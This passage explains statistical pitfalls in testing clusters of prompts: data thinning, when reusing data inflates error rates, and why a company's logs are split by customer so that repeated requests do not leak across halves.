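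Gao and colleagues developed a test for hierarchical clustering that accounts for how the clusters arose. Another option is *data thinning*, which splits each measurement, rather than the list of prompts, into two independent parts. But according to *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024), using it in practice can amount to assuming that there are no clusters.

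The company can usually avoid this difficulty because it wants to compare grades and can form its clusters from the prompts alone. If it also chooses the number of clusters and the comparison without looking at the grades, it may not need to split the data. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that using data twice is harmless when the result that suggested a hypothesis is independent of the result that tests it. This exception is reasonable, but it doesn't apply if someone chose a factor because the adjusted gap looked right.

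If the company splits its logs, it should keep all of a customer's prompts in the same half. Otherwise, a customer who sends the same request 50 times would appear in both halves, and a pattern specific to that customer would seem to pass the test. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) notes that splitting does not produce independent samples when the observations depend on each other.
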